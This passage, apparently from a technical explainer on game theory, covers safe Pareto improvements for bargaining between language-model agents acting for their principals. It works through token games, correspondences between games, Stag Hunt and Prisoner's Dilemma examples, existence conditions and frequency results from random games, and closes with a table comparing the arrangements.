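The token payoffs in this design differ from the original ones only by a constant, so the principals can show language-model agents the original numbers. Conflict also hurts each player as much as before, so the players have no new reason to take risks. But agents that dare more often for some other reason can still cancel the gain. If both dare 30% of the time in the token game, each player's expected payoff is 2.25, including the bettor's payment, compared with 2.67 in the mixed equilibrium of the original game.

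The arrangement works only if money can make up for whatever is at stake. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also require that the players make no other commitments before the sale, that the bettor cannot influence play, and that the players learn nothing about each other from the price.

### Working from weaker correspondences

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) ask what follows from any given set of correspondences, whether or not they come from isomorphic games. They treat each game as a variable whose value is its outcome, and each correspondence as a constraint on which pairs of outcomes can occur together. Each way of assigning an outcome to every game represents one theory of how the agents play. A game is a safe improvement on another if it does at least as well under every theory that satisfies all the constraints.

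One of their examples is a pair of Stag Hunts. In the table, the original payoffs come first.

| | Cooperate | Play safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 8, 8 → 9, 8 | 0, 4 → 1, 3 |
| **Play safe** | 4, 0 → 4, 1 | 7, 7 → 7, 7 |

These games are not isomorphic, but every change makes cooperating more attractive relative to playing safe. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore propose that a player who would have cooperated in the original game still cooperates in the new one, while a player who would have played safe might do either.

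This constraint alone doesn't make the new game a safe improvement. If both players would have played safe in the original game, for 7 each, one of them might now cooperate alone and get only 1. The new game becomes a safe improvement if we add the constraint that players always reach a pure equilibrium, so they either both cooperate or both play safe. If they would have played safe, they now get either 7 each or 9 and 8. If they would have cooperated, they still do, and get 9 and 8 instead of 8 each.

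Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the equilibrium assumption questionable in games with several equilibria. It fails for agents that choose randomly and independently. If two such agents each cooperate 60% of the time, they make different choices in 48% of games.

With arbitrary constraints, checking whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. But Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that repeatedly chaining, intersecting and reversing correspondences finds every safe improvement for a class of constraints that includes all those mentioned so far. Correspondences from experiments may fall outside this class, but if there are only a few small games, a computer can check every combination of outcomes. Twelve games with four outcomes each have about 17 million combinations.

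Measured correspondences could serve as input to the framework, but with some caution, because it treats constraints as certain while a tester only observes how often an agent makes each choice. Suppose an agent cooperates 60% of the time in one game and 75% in the next. The two distributions of choices are at distance 0.15, so they do not match exactly. But suppose one random number between 0 and 1 determines both choices, and the agent cooperates when the number is below 0.60 in the first game and below 0.75 in the second. Then a looser correspondence always holds, in which the agent cooperates in the second game whenever it cooperates in the first.

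To establish this correspondence, a tester only has to show that the rate of cooperation does not fall. Chaining such steps adds no mismatch, whereas the errors in a chain of approximate matches add up. Sampling error still accumulates. If each of ten measured correspondences has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%.

Looser correspondences help less in bargaining. If testers establish only that agents demand at least as often in the transformed Demand Game as in the original, a one-sided demand could still become a clash of leaders. That would leave the country that would have won the desert 1 point worse off, so this correspondence does not prove that the transformed game is safe.

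### When every new outcome beats every old one

A simple SPI needs no matching between the outcomes of the two games, because every outcome of the new game is at least as good for everyone as every outcome of the original, after elimination. For example, an agreement to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 gives both players 3 instead of the 1 they would get by default. The agents don't have to play anything, so no new prompt can change their behavior.

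A simple SPI still relies on the elimination assumption. If one agent would have defected while the other cooperated, the defector's principal is worse off, receiving 3 instead of 5. This could well happen with language models, since many cooperate in Prisoner's Dilemma stories.

In bargaining, simple SPIs are rare because a single agreement has to give each player at least its best possible default payoff. Suppose the players can make side payments and the reduced game has more than one possible pair of payoffs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that a simple SPI then exists exactly when

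Σ Bᵢ ≤ W,

where Bᵢ is player i's best payoff in the reduced game and W is the highest total payoff in the full game. In the Demand Game, each country could get 2 by default, but no outcome is worth more than 2 in total, so the condition would require 4 ≤ 2. In the version of Chicken with an option to concede, it would require 10 ≤ 8. Players who each hope for the larger share typically want more in total than there is to divide.

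Sauerberg and Oesterheld also counted how often SPIs exist in 350,000 random two-player games with three to nine actions per player. Simple SPIs existed in 7.5% of the games, and in 10.1% with side payments. Token games with side payments provided an SPI in 46.3% of games, but in most of these only one player could gain. The figures for simple SPIs probably overstate how often they could settle a real dispute, because players in random games often have compatible interests.

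Eliminating more actions raises these numbers. If players also never use actions that are strictly dominated by a random mixture of other actions, simple SPIs exist in 10.0% of the games instead of 7.5%. But agents must then recognize that a mixture of two actions is better than a third, which is harder than comparing two actions.

| Arrangement | What must be true of the agent | What the other side must verify | What remains exposed to framing |
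|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing outcomes | It chooses as if the original outcome were final | That the recorded choice is the real default | The default itself, and the agent's reaction if it learns of the swap |
| Renegotiation | Its default is computable, and it does not treat a program differently for being willing to renegotiate | The other program's code and the run that produced the default | The default, and reactions to the text of the other program |
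| Token games | It plays the token game as it would have played the original | The token moves, any lottery, and the actions or payments that follow | Story, labels and scale; scale matters less with an outside bettor |
| Inference from known correspondences | It satisfies every correspondence in the argument | The evidence for each correspondence | Every correspondence that comes from a test with particular prompts |
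| Simple SPIs | It would never have played the eliminated actions | That everyone carries out the agreement | Whether the agent would have played a dominated action by default |
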